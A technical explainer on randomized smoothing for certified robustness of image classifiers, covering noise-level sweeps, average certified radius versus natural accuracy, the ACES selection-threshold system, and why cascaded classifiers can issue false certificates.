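A smoothed classifier has two noise levels, one for the noise added to the training pictures and one for the noise that CERTIFY and PREDICT add at inference. A researcher can therefore sweep the noise in two ways. They can train a new network at each noise level and evaluate it at that level, which gives one point per network, or train a single network and run CERTIFY on it at several inference levels. The second sweep takes much less computation because it needs no further training. The two sweeps look alike on a plot, where each is a row of points labelled with σ.

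More noise permits larger radii because, at a fixed p_A, the certified radius and its ceiling both grow in proportion to σ. But p_A usually falls as σ rises, because a noisier copy shows less of the picture. On a CIFAR-10 picture, the noise vector has a typical length of σ√3072, which is about 14 at σ = 0.25 and about 55 at σ = 1.0. The greatest possible distance between two such pictures is also about 55. As fine detail disappears, the base classifier makes more mistakes and NAC tends to fall.

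### A new network at each noise level

Horváth and colleagues trained three ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with the Consistency method, each with the same σ in training and at inference. A dash marks a radius larger than the network can certify.

| σ | NAC | ACR | Certified at 0.5 | at 1.0 | at 1.5 | at 2.0 | at 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 63.6% | 0.512 | 54.0% | – | – | – | – |
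| 0.5 | 57.0% | 0.806 | 48.8% | 42.2% | 34.8% | – | – |
| 1.0 | 45.6% | 1.023 | 39.6% | 35.0% | 29.4% | 24.4% | 16.6% |

None of the three dominates another, so all three are on the frontier of this small comparison. Raising σ from 0.25 to 0.5 lowers accuracy by 6.6 points and adds 0.294 to the ACR. Raising it from 0.5 to 1.0 lowers accuracy by 11.4 points and adds only 0.217.

(The same paper also lists 63.8% and 0.509, 57.2% and 0.800, and 45.0% and 0.997. Those figures belong to a combined system that sends every picture to the smoothed network. Horváth and colleagues attribute the lower ACR to a stricter confidence level, which the combined system needs because it runs two tests. By the ceiling formula, this can shorten a radius by at most about 0.025σ, which explains less than half of the drop at σ = 1.0.)

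At every radius in the table that two of the networks can both certify, the one with less noise certifies more pictures. The network at σ = 1.0 has the largest ACR only because it can certify radii beyond the other networks' ceilings. Up to a radius of 1.91, the ceiling at σ = 0.5, the area under its curve, calculated as before, is about 0.67, compared with 0.81 for the network at σ = 0.5. Beyond 1.91, the noisier network adds another 0.36, which puts it ahead. The network at σ = 0.5 is still the best choice for someone who only expects alterations of up to 1.0.

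### One network at many noise levels

For the second kind of sweep, Horváth and colleagues varied the inference noise up to 1.5 for ResNet-110 networks trained with SmoothAdv on CIFAR-10. They added a network trained without noise. Each cell gives NAC and then ACR.

| Training noise | Inference 0.25 | Inference 0.5 | Inference 1.0 | Inference 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 13.0%, 0.027 | 11.0%, 0.030 | 9.2%, 0.165 | 9.6%, 0.210 |
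| 0.25 | 74.0%, 0.546 | 43.6%, 0.379 | 18.8%, 0.154 | 11.6%, 0.233 |
| 0.5 | 53.0%, 0.416 | 58.6%, 0.726 | 30.4%, 0.390 | 14.0%, 0.334 |
| 1.0 | 43.8%, 0.359 | 44.2%, 0.621 | 47.4%, 0.844 | 37.2%, 0.597 |

Each of the three noise-trained networks does best at or close to its own training noise. The full results cover ten inference noise levels for each network, and only four of the thirty points are on the joint frontier. Three are the networks evaluated at their training noise. The fourth is the network trained at 0.5 and evaluated at 0.625, which has 53.8% accuracy and an ACR of 0.729. Its accuracy is 4.8 points lower than at 0.5, and its ACR is 0.003 higher.

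Lowering the inference noise doesn't recover the accuracy lost by training with more noise. At an inference noise of 0.25, the network trained at 0.25 gets 74.0% right and the network trained at 1.0 gets 43.8%, so training noise alone accounts for a difference of about thirty points. The network trained at 0.5 even becomes less accurate when the inference noise is lowered, perhaps because it wasn't trained on images with so little noise.

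Raising the inference noise above the training level does much more damage, and a network trained without noise is nearly useless. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar collapse in certified accuracy for such networks on ImageNet as well as CIFAR-10.

On the right-hand side of the table, the network trained at 0.25 oddly loses accuracy while its ACR rises from 0.154 to 0.233 as inference noise goes from 1.0 to 1.5. At 1.5, the network trained without noise has an ACR of 0.210 and an accuracy of 9.6%. It also certifies 9.6% of the pictures at every listed radius from 0 to 1.0, as one would expect from a classifier that returns a single class almost regardless of the picture. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) reports accuracy per class for CIFAR-10 networks trained without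 noise. At σ = 0.5, more than three quarters of the classes had an accuracy of zero and the best class had 98%. So the constant classifier from the argument against ACR can arise in practice if the inference noise is high enough.

### A classifier that noise leaves unchanged

Some of the change in results across noise levels comes from the measurement. The clearest example is a two-class linear base classifier, whose smoothed version is the same at every noise level.

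Suppose a picture lies at distance d from the flat boundary, on the correct side. Only the part of the noise at right angles to the boundary matters, and this part has standard deviation σ. A noisy copy therefore stays on the correct side with probability p_A = Φ(d/σ). Substituting this into the formula for the radius gives

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\Phi(d/\sigma)\right) = d$$

For any σ, the smoothed classifier returns the same class as the base classifier, and its radius is the distance to the boundary. But CERTIFY's result differs from that radius. The next table shows its results for four invented pictures, with 100,000 copies of each, α = 0.001 and vote counts equal to their expected values.

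| True distance | Reported at σ = 0.25 | at σ = 0.5 | at σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.004 | abstains |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 1.5 | 0.95 | 1.46 | 1.48 |
| 3.0 | 0.95 | 1.91 | 2.92 |
| **ACR** | 0.60 | 0.97 | 1.22 |
| **NAC** | 100% | 100% | 75% |

The true mean distance is 1.25 and the true accuracy is 100% at all three levels. The reported ACR still doubles as σ rises, because the ceiling of 3.81σ cuts off the two larger radii at σ = 0.25 and the largest one at σ = 0.5. NAC falls at σ = 1.0 because the vote on the first picture is so close to even that PREDICT also abstains. On a plot, these results would look like a trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

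The picture at distance 0.01 is a contrived example. With 100,000 noisy copies, abstention typically affects only pictures within about 0.012σ of the boundary, and few real pictures should be that close. With 100 copies, PREDICT needs about two thirds of the votes, so it tends to abstain on pictures closer than roughly 0.4σ. A noise sweep with only 100 copies could therefore noticeably lower the measured NAC even if the classifier didn't change.

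The ceiling matters in real sweeps too. Here is the CIFAR-10 network trained at σ = 1.0 again, now with its certified accuracy at fixed radii:

| Inference noise | ACR | Certified at 0.5 | at 1.0 | at 1.5 | at 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.359 | 37.2% | – | – | – |
| 0.5 | 0.621 | 38.4% | 31.8% | 26.2% | – |
| 0.75 | 0.787 | 39.8% | 31.8% | 27.0% | 20.0% |
| 1.0 | 0.844 | 38.0% | 32.2% | 25.0% | 19.4% |
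| 1.5 | 0.597 | 29.0% | 23.6% | 18.0% | 12.6% |

As σ rises to the training noise level, the values in each column barely change, although the ACR more than doubles. (With 500 test pictures, one picture is 0.2 points.) At σ = 0.25, the ceiling is 0.95 and the whole ACR is 0.359. At σ = 1.0, the area under the curve up to 0.95 is about 0.37, so nearly all of the rise in ACR comes from the higher ceiling. In this range the network behaves much like the linear classifier. At σ = 1.5 every column falls, which is a real deterioration.

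The higher ceiling still helps users, since only a proven radius counts as a guarantee. Proving a radius of 2.0 at σ = 0.25 would take about 10¹⁶ noisy copies, so in practice it requires more noise. But the larger ACR isn't evidence that the classifier has become harder to fool.

The ceiling's contribution to the ImageNet sweep is harder to estimate, because each point is a different network. At σ = 0.25, certified accuracy is about 49% at radius 0.75, and the area calculation puts roughly 40% of the pictures at the ceiling. The true radii of those pictures could be much larger than 0.95, so an ACR of 0.512 may considerably understate that network's robustness.

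### Shrinking regions and uneven classes

Most classifiers aren't linear, and smoothing changes them. It can relabel points in a small region of one class because most of their noisy copies fall outside that region. Mohapatra and colleagues call this the shrinking phenomenon and prove that it happens to any bounded region once σ is large enough.

They show that a ball-shaped region of radius ρ in d dimensions, with c classes, has vanished once σ exceeds ρ√(c/d). The number of dimensions matters because noisy copies land about σ√d from the picture, and if this is well beyond ρ, hardly any stay inside the ball. They also consider regions that extend to infinity but fit on one side of a flat boundary. With two classes, every such region shrinks at high noise unless it fills that whole side, as it does in the special case of a linear classifier.

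All pictures with pixel values between 0 and 1 fit into a ball of radius √d/2. CERTIFY treats every problem as one class against the rest, so the number of classes c is 2, and a class whose region lies inside this ball loses all its certificates at σ of about 0.71. Networks trained at σ = 1.0 do certify pictures, so their class regions must extend outside the ball. Training with noise pushes the regions outwards, which only partly offsets the shrinking caused by smoothing, and some classes lose far more than others.

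Mohapatra and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10, training a new network at each σ. Their table also gives the mean radius for only the correctly classified images.

| σ | Accuracy on worst class | on best class | ACR | Mean radius, correct pictures only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8% | 93.4% | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| 0.25 | 55.4% | 89.2% | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 42.4% | 81.9% | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| 1.0 | 20.8% | 72.8% | 0.50 | 1.07 |
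| 2.0 | 5.4% | 53.2% | 0.38 | 1.40 |
| 3.0 | 1.2% | 41.0% | 0.32 | 1.80 |

Dividing the ACR by the last column gives the share of pictures classified correctly, which drops from about 82% to 18%. The average radius of the correct pictures keeps growing, but from σ = 1.0 onwards there are too few of them to raise the ACR. Accuracy and ACR then fall together, so the sweep curve bends back and its far end is dominated by points at lower noise levels.

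Where the frontier bends depends on the training method. Raising σ from 0.5 to 1.0 still increases the ACR of the SmoothAdv networks above, from 0.726 to 0.844. For Gaussian-trained networks, the same step raises the ACR only from 0.533 to 0.537 and lowers NAC by 14 points. Horváth and colleagues measured this by running the Gaussian-trained networks inside their combined system, with every picture sent to the smoothed network.

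In one set of networks, accuracy at σ = 0.12 was 67% on cats and 92% on automobiles. At σ = 1.0, it was 22% on cats, the worst class, and 68% on ships. Training on ten or 25 noisy copies of each picture instead of one narrowed the gap slightly at most noise levels, but with 50 copies at σ = 0.5, accuracy on the worst class fell to zero. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) calls this unevenness a serious fairness issue and a reason to prefer smaller values of σ.

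### Does a denoiser remove the trade-off?

Newer systems often put a diffusion model in front of an ordinary classifier. The diffusion model removes the noise from each copy, so the classifier receives a nearly clean image. Neither model needs training for a particular σ, so these systems should avoid the accuracy loss caused by training on noise.

In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun and colleagues ran one such off-the-shelf system at several noise levels, with 10,000 copies per picture. On CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy at radius 0 was 86.6% at σ = 0.25, 73.5% at 0.5 and 48.0% at 1.0. On ImageNet, it was 74.4% at σ = 0.5 and 56.0% at 1.0. The paper gives no ACR for these runs, but the areas under the CIFAR-10 curves give estimates of roughly 0.49, 0.61 and 0.46. By these estimates, σ = 0.5 dominates σ = 1.0.

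The trade-off clearly remains. At σ = 0.5, the Consistency ResNet-50 had a certified accuracy at radius 0 of 55.4% on ImageNet. The denoiser system is 19 points higher, though it is also far larger, with 552 million parameters in the denoiser and 305 million in the classifier. Raising σ to 1.0 lowers the denoiser system's accuracy by 18.4 points, compared with 12.2 for the ResNet-50. Denoising raises the curve but does not flatten it, which makes sense, since no denoiser can restore detail that the noise has wiped out.

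On CIFAR-10, the curves for σ = 0.25 and σ = 0.5 cross before the σ = 0.25 curve reaches its ceiling. At radius 0.75, the system certifies 35.3% of the pictures with the lower noise and 38.2% with the higher. Sampling may partly explain even this difference, because with 10,000 copies at σ = 0.25, a picture can have at most three wrong votes and still get a radius of 0.75.

The best noise level also differs from picture to picture, which is why Sun and colleagues choose it for each input.

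Lin and colleagues try another way to avoid noise training. They approximate how noise would change the network's outputs, sample from the result, and report better certified accuracy than standard smoothing. Their approximation treats part of the network as linear around the picture, which is accurate for small changes. Noise of length 14 isn't small, so how far the method avoids the trade-off depends on how well the approximation holds.

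### Three networks are three points

Plots often join the points of a noise sweep with a line. This is fairly harmless when the points come from a single network at different inference noise levels, because anyone can run CERTIFY at a level in between and check. When each point is a separately trained network, the line between points represents networks that nobody has trained.

Drawing a straight line between trained networks can underestimate the frontier. If Horváth and colleagues had trained their ImageNet networks only at σ = 0.25 and 1.0, a line between those two points would give an average certified radius (ACR) of 0.70 at a natural accuracy (NAC) of 57.0%. Their third network, trained at σ = 0.5, has that NAC but an ACR of 0.806. A line through all three points could be wrong by a similar amount somewhere else, and checking would require training more networks. They plot their combined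 systems against these individual networks, so a line that runs too low would make the combined systems look too good.

Consistency training has settings of its own, and these varied too. Horváth and colleagues used the values reported to give the largest ACR, except at σ = 0.25 on ImageNet, where no values had been reported and they chose their own. Other settings at the same σ would have produced other points, possibly with better accuracy.

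One can reach the straight line without training anything by tossing a coin for each picture, independently of what it shows, to choose between two of the networks. On average, the result lies halfway between their points, so the networks at σ = 0.25 and 0.5 would give a NAC of 60.3% and an ACR of 0.659. Each certificate holds for the network that the coin picked, but the same picture could get a different answer after another toss.

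## How does a selection threshold trace a frontier?

Sending easy pictures to a network with guarantees and the rest to a more accurate network is better than choosing between the two by coin toss, which ignores the picture. The network with guarantees classifies most of the easy pictures correctly anyway. *Certify or Predict* (Müller, Balunovic and Vechev, 2021) describes such a system, called ACE, in which a selector decides which of two networks classifies each input. The core network can be any accurate network, and needs no guarantees or retraining. The certification network is smaller and has provable guarantees.

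ACE gets its certificates from deterministic methods rather than smoothing. These methods calculate limits on what a network can output when the picture changes by up to a given amount. The proofs have no sampling error, but the calculation is usually practical only for small networks. The main result is for CIFAR-10, with an attacker who may change every pixel value by up to 2/255. ACE has a NAC of 90.1% and is provably right under every such change for 27.5% of the pictures. Müller and colleagues say that nobody had previously combined such high accuracy with a meaningful guarantee in this setting. ACE's result has no ACR because the guarantee is for one fixed size of change.

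The code published with the paper, eth-sri's *ACE*, offers two kinds of selector, both with a threshold that the user can set. One is a separate network trained for the task. The other selects the certification network if that network's output is concentrated on few classes, which requires retraining the certification network with an extra term in its loss.

### The entropy rule

Horváth and colleagues carried the design over to randomized smoothing and named their version ACES. Its answer on a picture x is

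$$F(x) = S(x)\cdot C(x) + (1 - S(x))\cdot K(x)$$

C(x) is the class from the smoothed certification network, K(x) is the class from the core network, and S(x) is the selector's decision, either 1 or 0. The formula works as an if-else rule. It outputs C(x) when S(x) is 1, because the second term is then zero, and K(x) when S(x) is 0. The core network computes K(x) from a single pass over the image, without noise.

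The selector measures how widely the certification network spreads its probabilities over the classes. If the network gives class k the probability p_k and there are m classes, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{m} p_k \log_m p_k$$

With the logarithm taken to base m, the entropy H ranges from 0, when one class has all the probability, to 1, when all classes are equally probable. The rule selects the certification network if H is at most the selection threshold θ.

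The same θ is stricter on some datasets than on others. An even split between two classes has an entropy of 0.10 on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and 0.30 on CIFAR-10, which has ten. On ImageNet, a threshold of 0.3 admits an even split between seven classes.

ACES smooths this rule as well. It applies the rule to many noisy copies of the picture and follows the majority, so S(x) is 1 when the median entropy of the copies is at most θ. The selector has to be robust too, since an attacker who could push a picture over to the core network would get around the guarantee. CERTIFY therefore runs once for the selector and once for the certification network. The selection can end in three ways:

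- **Certification network.** A proven majority of copies favours this network. If one class also has a proven majority of its votes, ACES returns that class. The radius is the smaller of the selector's and the certification network's. If no class has a proven majority, ACES abstains.
- **Core network.** A proven majority favours the core network. ACES returns its class with a radius of zero.
- **Undecided.** The selector's vote is too close to call. If both networks give the same class, and that class has a proven majority in the certification network, ACES returns it with a radius of zero. Otherwise it abstains.

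Undecided votes should be rare. With 100,000 copies and ACES's error level of 0.0005 per test, a vote is undecided only if the share falls between roughly 49.5% and 50.5%. Horváth and colleagues found that the selector abstained very rarely.

Here is one invented picture at σ = 0.5. The certification network classifies it correctly with a radius of 1.00.

| θ | Lower bound on the share of copies with entropy at most θ | Selector's radius | Radius ACES returns |
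|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | below 0.5, core network selected | – | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.691 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.933 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.4 | 0.999 | 1.55 | 1.00 |

The selector starts sending the picture to the certification network somewhere between θ = 0.1 and θ = 0.2, but the selector's narrow majority limits the picture's radius at first. The picture doesn't get the full radius that the certification network can prove until θ = 0.4.

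### From one network to the other on ImageNet

The main ImageNet experiment uses a ResNet-50 trained with the Consistency method as the certification network, at σ = 0.5. The core network is an EfficientNet-B7, which is larger, more accurate and trained for clean images. In the next table, "selected" is the share of images that the selector provably sends to the certification network.

| θ | NAC | ACR | Certified accuracy at 1.0 | Selected | Selected with a selector radius of at least 1.0 |
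|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.4% | 0.000 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 80.0% | 0.530 | 28.2% | 45.0% | 31.8% |
| 0.2 | 75.4% | 0.682 | 35.8% | 63.8% | 47.8% |
| 0.3 | 68.8% | 0.744 | 39.2% | 78.0% | 62.8% |
| 0.4 | 62.4% | 0.777 | 40.2% | 90.2% | 76.4% |
| 0.5 | 59.2% | 0.795 | 41.8% | 96.8% | 88.0% |
| 1.0 | 57.2% | 0.800 | 42.2% | 100% | 100% |

At θ = 0 the core network classifies every input, because a network's output practically never has an entropy of exactly zero. At θ = 1 every output meets the threshold, so the certification network classifies every input.

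Choosing between these two extremes at random would give a straight line. At a NAC of 80.0%, that line has an ACR of 0.104, while ACES has 0.530. A selector with access to the correct labels could use the certification network only for images that this network certifies correctly, and would reach an ACR of 0.800 without losing any accuracy. The actual selector uses entropy, which measures how concentrated an output is, but an output can be concentrated on the wrong class.

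### Which pictures move first

The test set has 500 pictures, so one percentage point equals five pictures. "Correct answers lost" is a net figure because a few pictures may go from wrong to right.

| Change in θ | Pictures moved | Correct answers lost | ACR gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 225 | 17 | 0.530 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 94 | 23 | 0.152 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 71 | 33 | 0.062 |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 61 | 32 | 0.033 |
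| 0.4 to 0.5 | 33 | 16 | 0.018 |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | 16 | 10 | 0.005 |

(The counts of moved pictures come from CERTIFY and the accuracies from PREDICT, so a picture with a close vote could be out of place.)

The first pictures to switch networks have low entropy even under noise, meaning that the certification network assigns nearly all its probability to one class on most of their noisy copies. That class is usually the same from copy to copy, which makes p_A high and the radius large. These also tend to be easy pictures that both networks classify correctly, so switching them reduces accuracy very little.

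The curve bends more because the first step loses little accuracy than because it adds large radii. This step, to θ = 0.1, moves 45% of the pictures and brings 66% of the final ACR, but only 13% of the total loss in accuracy. It doesn't favour the largest radii, since at every listed radius from 0.25 to 1.75, certified accuracy at θ = 0.1 is between 63% and 67% of its value at θ = 1.

At the other end, raising θ from 0.3 to 1.0 moves 110 pictures, loses 58 correct answers and increases ACR by 0.056. The certification network's probabilities on these pictures are spread out under noise. The network often misclassifies them, and its radius is probably small even when it is right.

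Some of the ACR gained after the first step comes from pictures that were already selected. At θ = 0.1, the selector's radius is at least 1.75 for 21.0% of the test pictures, fewer than half of those selected. At θ = 0.2, it is at least 1.75 for 36.4% of the test pictures. A picture that has just crossed the threshold has a narrow majority and so a small selector radius, which means most of the increase must come from pictures selected earlier, like the invented one above at θ = 0.3 and 0.4.

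Horváth and colleagues also plotted whether the certification network can correctly certify each picture at a radius of 3.0 against the picture's median entropy. The share of certifiable pictures drops quickly as entropy increases, though certifiable and uncertifiable pictures overlap in entropy. Entropy works as a selection rule because of this drop, and the overlap is one reason the curve stays below that of a selector given the right answers.

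### ACR can't fall, but accuracy can rise

In the table, ACR goes up with every increase in θ. For any pair of networks, raising θ can't lower ACR. With one picture and a fixed set of noisy copies, the copies' entropies don't depend on θ, so a higher threshold can only add copies that count towards choosing the certification network. The selector's radius for that choice therefore grows or stays the same. The certification network's class and radius don't depend on θ either, so the smaller of the two radii can't shrink. If the class is wrong, the picture counts as zero at every threshold.

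Core answers always count as zero in the ACR, so moving a picture out of the core network can't lower its contribution, and the average can't fall. For the same reason, certified accuracy can't fall at any radius above zero. Drawing fresh noise for each threshold could cause small dips from sampling error, but reusing the same noisy copies prevents them.

Certified accuracy at radius 0 is an exception. Horváth and colleagues count correct core answers there, because ACES returns them with a radius of zero. Their tables list 83.4% at θ = 0, even though no answer has a useful guarantee at that threshold. At θ = 0.1, certified accuracy is 80.0% at radius 0 and 33.6% at radius 0.25. The high value at radius 0 doesn't distort the ACR, because a single point on the radius axis adds no area.

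Moving a picture from the core network to the certification network lowers natural accuracy if only the core network classifies it correctly, and raises it if only the certification network does. The first case is far more common because the core network is much more accurate. A move can also turn an abstention into a correct answer. With the Consistency network at σ = 0.25, NAC is 63.6% at θ = 0.7 and 63.8% at θ = 0.8, a difference of one picture. The ACR is 0.509 at both settings, so θ = 0.8 dominates θ = 0.7.

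With a Gaussian-trained certification network at σ = 0.5, NAC rises and then falls near the end of the sweep. It is 59.8% at θ = 0.7, 60.0% at 0.8 and 59.8% at 0.9, with ACRs of 0.716, 0.717 and 0.717, so θ = 0.8 dominates both neighbouring settings.

These are tiny differences, but a sweep can also start with a dominated point, and there the difference in ACR is large. With a SmoothAdv-trained certification network at σ = 1.0, raising θ from 0 to 0.1 moves 59 ImageNet pictures. The ACR goes from zero to 0.254, while NAC stays at 83.4%. The core network on its own is then a point on the sweep curve but not on the frontier, because the setting at θ = 0.1 dominates it. (A loss of a fraction of a point could go unnoticed on 500 pictures.)

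Because ACR never falls as θ rises, one can find the frontier in a threshold sweep by scanning down from θ = 1 and keeping a setting only if its NAC is higher than that of every setting kept so far. Any rejected setting is either dominated or a duplicate, because a kept setting with a higher threshold has at least the same NAC and at least the same ACR. This shortcut doesn't work for a noise sweep, where ACR and NAC can fall together.

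### Why a sweep needs many thresholds

On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, a threshold of 0.5 sends 85.8% of the pictures to a MACER-trained certification network but only 20.2% to a SmoothAdv-trained one. The SmoothAdv network tends to spread its probabilities more widely. It can still certify large radii, because the certificate depends only on which class comes first on each noisy copy, not by how much. Two systems should therefore be compared along their curves, not at equal values of θ.

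Evenly spaced thresholds can also leave large gaps in the frontier. For the SmoothAdv network at σ = 1.0 on CIFAR-10, θ = 0.9 selects 46.6% of the images and θ = 1.0 selects all of them. Over that step, NAC drops from 82.6% to 47.6% and the ACR rises from 0.536 to 0.841. Most of the trade-off lies between these two settings, where a table in steps of 0.1 has no points. The first four steps in the same table together raise the ACR by only 0.030.

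Trying extra thresholds takes very little compute. Most of the compute goes to running the noisy copies through the certification network, which gives a class and an entropy for each copy. These don't depend on θ, and neither do the core network's outputs, so all of them can be stored and reused. Each new threshold then requires only counting how many entropies lie at or below it and recalculating the confidence bound.

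Horváth and colleagues took 23.8 hours on one graphics card to evaluate more than 100 thresholds on the 500 ImageNet pictures. The CIFAR-10 pictures took 10.8 hours. Repeating the computation for each of 100 thresholds would have taken more than three months for ImageNet. In a noise sweep, by contrast, the copies change with σ, so every new inference noise level needs new passes through the network.

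The stored answers can also be reused when the core network is replaced. Running the new core network once over the clean test images is enough to draw a complete new curve.

ACE's components can be evaluated separately in the same way, and according to eth-sri this gives the same natural and certified accuracies as running the whole system. This doesn't work for accuracy under actual attacks, which depends on how the selector and both networks respond to the same altered image. Combining separate runs then gives only approximate lower bounds, which are typically well below the true accuracy.

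The system does not reduce the computation needed to classify a new picture, because the selector has to process many noisy copies even when the core network classifies it. The core network adds very little computation because it runs once per picture, while the certification network runs thousands of times. Horváth and colleagues could therefore use a much larger core network.

### A selector with its own training

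In the deterministic setting of ACE, a separately trained selector works much better than the entropy rule. Horváth and colleagues also tried one for ACES on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, with a Gaussian-trained certification network and a very accurate core network, LaNet.

They ran 1,000 noisy copies of each training picture through the certification network and counted how many it classified correctly. They labeled a picture "certification network" if the fraction classified correctly was at least η. They then trained a second network, with the same architecture and method, to predict these labels. They tried two values of η, 0.5 and 0.95, and varied the threshold on the second network's output.

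| Selector | Setting | NAC | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | θ = 0.1 | 98.0% | 0.189 |
| Trained, η = 0.95 | θ = 0.2 | 98.0% | 0.061 |
| Entropy | θ = 0.3 | 94.6% | 0.303 |
| Trained, η = 0.95 | θ = 0.5 | 91.6% | 0.240 |
| Entropy | θ = 0.4 | 90.4% | 0.358 |
| Trained, η = 0.5 | θ = 0.2 | 87.2% | 0.301 |

At a NAC of 98.0%, the entropy rule has three times the ACR of the trained selectors. Excluding the two ends of the sweep, where either selector sends every input to one network, only one listed setting of the trained selectors, with a NAC of 98.6% and an ACR of 0.021, is not dominated by any listed setting of the entropy rule.

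Horváth and colleagues don't explain why the result is the reverse of ACE's. The selector's training labels may have been too favourable to the certification network, which had already trained on these pictures and so probably got more of them right than it would get on new ones. The selector would then learn to send it too many pictures. The selector with η = 0.5 fits this explanation, because it sends every test picture to the certification network from θ = 0.3 upwards. The comparison covers one dataset, one noise level and one training method, so a better way of training the selector could still change the ranking. The entropy rule would still have the practical advantage of needing no training of its own in ACES.

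### A separate curve for each noise level

Every certification network has its own threshold curve, and the user of a combined system has to choose σ as well as θ. For the Consistency networks on ImageNet, σ = 1.0 looks like the best choice on a plot of ACR against NAC. Each listed setting with σ = 0.25 or 0.5 in which the certification network is used at all is dominated by some listed setting with σ = 1.0. For example, ACES with σ = 1.0 and θ = 0.2 has a NAC of 81.8% and an ACR of 0.559, compared with 80.0% and 0.530 for σ = 0.5 and θ = 0.1.

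This reversal is surprising because none of the three Consistency networks dominates another when used alone. The network at σ = 1.0 has only 45.6% accuracy by itself, but in a combined system the core network classifies the pictures that this network handles badly. Its high maximum radius remains useful for the pictures it keeps. A user who wants high natural accuracy can therefore use much more noise in the certification network than in a classifier that must handle every picture. Horváth and colleagues claim gains over single networks of 15.8 points of NAC at equal ACR, or 0.14 of ACR at equal NAC.

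The dominated setting may still be the better one to use. Here are the two again:

| Setting | NAC | ACR | Certified at 0.5 | at 1.0 | at 1.5 | at 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5, θ = 0.1 | 80.0% | 0.530 | 32.6% | 28.2% | 23.0% | – |
| σ = 1.0, θ = 0.2 | 81.8% | 0.559 | 22.2% | 19.2% | 15.4% | 13.2% |

The system with less noise certifies about ten more images per hundred at radius 0.5 and nearly eight more at 1.5. As with the single networks, its ACR is lower only because its maximum certifiable radius is smaller. For someone who expects perturbations of at most 1.0, giving up 1.8 points of accuracy for nine points of certified accuracy could well be worthwhile.

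These results date from 2022. All noisy copies in ACES have the same σ, so the selector can only choose between a guarantee at that noise level and no guarantee. Later systems, such as the dual smoothing system of Sun and colleagues, choose the noise level for each input. The idea is older than ACES, but Horváth and colleagues noted that earlier attempts were often statistically unsound.

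## When is the certificate of a combined system valid?

An attacker who alters a picture given to a combined system can change a network's answer or change which network answers. Certificates for the individual networks cover only the first kind of change. A combined system belongs on a plot of ACR against NAC only if the proof of its radii covers the whole system, including the rule that chooses between the networks.

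A small example shows what goes wrong otherwise. Two networks take a single number as input and return "cat" below a threshold and "dog" above it. The threshold is 0 for network 1 and 3 for network 2. A network has a certificate at an input if its answer stays the same within a distance of 1. The system uses network 1 if it has a certificate, and network 2 otherwise.

| Input | Network 1 | Network 2 | System |
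|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | dog, no certificate | cat, certified | cat, "certified" |
| 1.2 | dog, certified | cat, certified | dog, "certified" |

At 0.8 the system certifies the answer "cat" everywhere within a distance of 1, but at 1.2, only 0.4 away, it returns "dog". Both networks' own certificates are true, but the system's is false because it relies on network 1 having no certificate at 0.8, and nobody has proved that this also holds nearby.

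### False certificates in cascades

*On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses a counterexample of this kind to prove that a cascade can issue false certificates even if its networks never do. The proof covers cascades that try networks in a fixed order and return the answer and certificate of the first one that certifies its answer for a given distance. If none does, the cascade returns the last network's answer without a certificate. Wong and colleagues had built such cascades in 2018, and Blum and colleagues had studied them in theory.

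To find out how much this matters in practice, Mangal and colleagues attacked 15 cascades trained by Wong and colleagues. The attack looked for an altered picture within the certified distance that got a different answer. Five of the results are below. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits. "False certificates" is the share of correct, supposedly certified answers that the attack changed.

| Dataset and permitted change | Best single network, certified accuracy | Cascade, claimed certified accuracy | False certificates | Cascade, accuracy under attack |
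|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 per pixel | 95.54% | 96.33% | 88.71% | 11.17% |
| MNIST, 0.3 per pixel | 56.21% | 65.41% | 88.87% | 7.67% |
| MNIST, Euclidean distance 1.58 | 43.52% | 75.58% | 44.72% | 43.46% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 per pixel | 52.65% | 64.87% | 10.47% | 58.15% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean distance 36/255 | 50.26% | 58.72% | 2.70% | 57.17% |

In the third row, the cascade seems to certify 32 points more than the best single network, but none of that gain remains under attack. The attack found false certificates in all 15 cascades.

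Mangal and colleagues also write that a cascade's accuracy under attack is almost always below the certified accuracy of its best single network. In their full table, however, it is lower for only seven of the 15 cascades, all on MNIST, and higher for all seven cascades on CIFAR-10. This doesn't show that the CIFAR-10 certificates are valid, since a better attack could lower those accuracies further.

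They propose a weighted vote as a valid alternative. Within the certified distance, only the networks without a certificate can change their answers, and in the worst case they all switch to the runner-up. The ensemble gets a certificate only if the certified votes for the winner outnumber the certified votes for any other class plus all the uncertified votes. In their thought experiment, three networks are each correct and certified on 50 of 100 pictures. If two of the three are correct and certified on each of 75 pictures, the ensemble is correct and certified on those 75. On realistic datasets, they found it difficult to get any improvement.

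### The smaller of two radii

ACES avoids the problem by certifying its entropy-based selector too. Horváth and colleagues prove its radius in two steps. For any alteration smaller than the selector's radius, the selector still picks the certification network. For any alteration smaller than that network's own radius, the network still returns the same class. Both statements hold below the smaller of the two radii, so the whole system's answer can't change there:

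$$R = \min(R_{\text{selector}},\, R_{\text{classifier}})$$

Both radii are estimated by sampling, so either could be too large by chance. If each test has an error level of 0.0005, the probability that at least one fails is at most 0.001, even if the failures are not independent.

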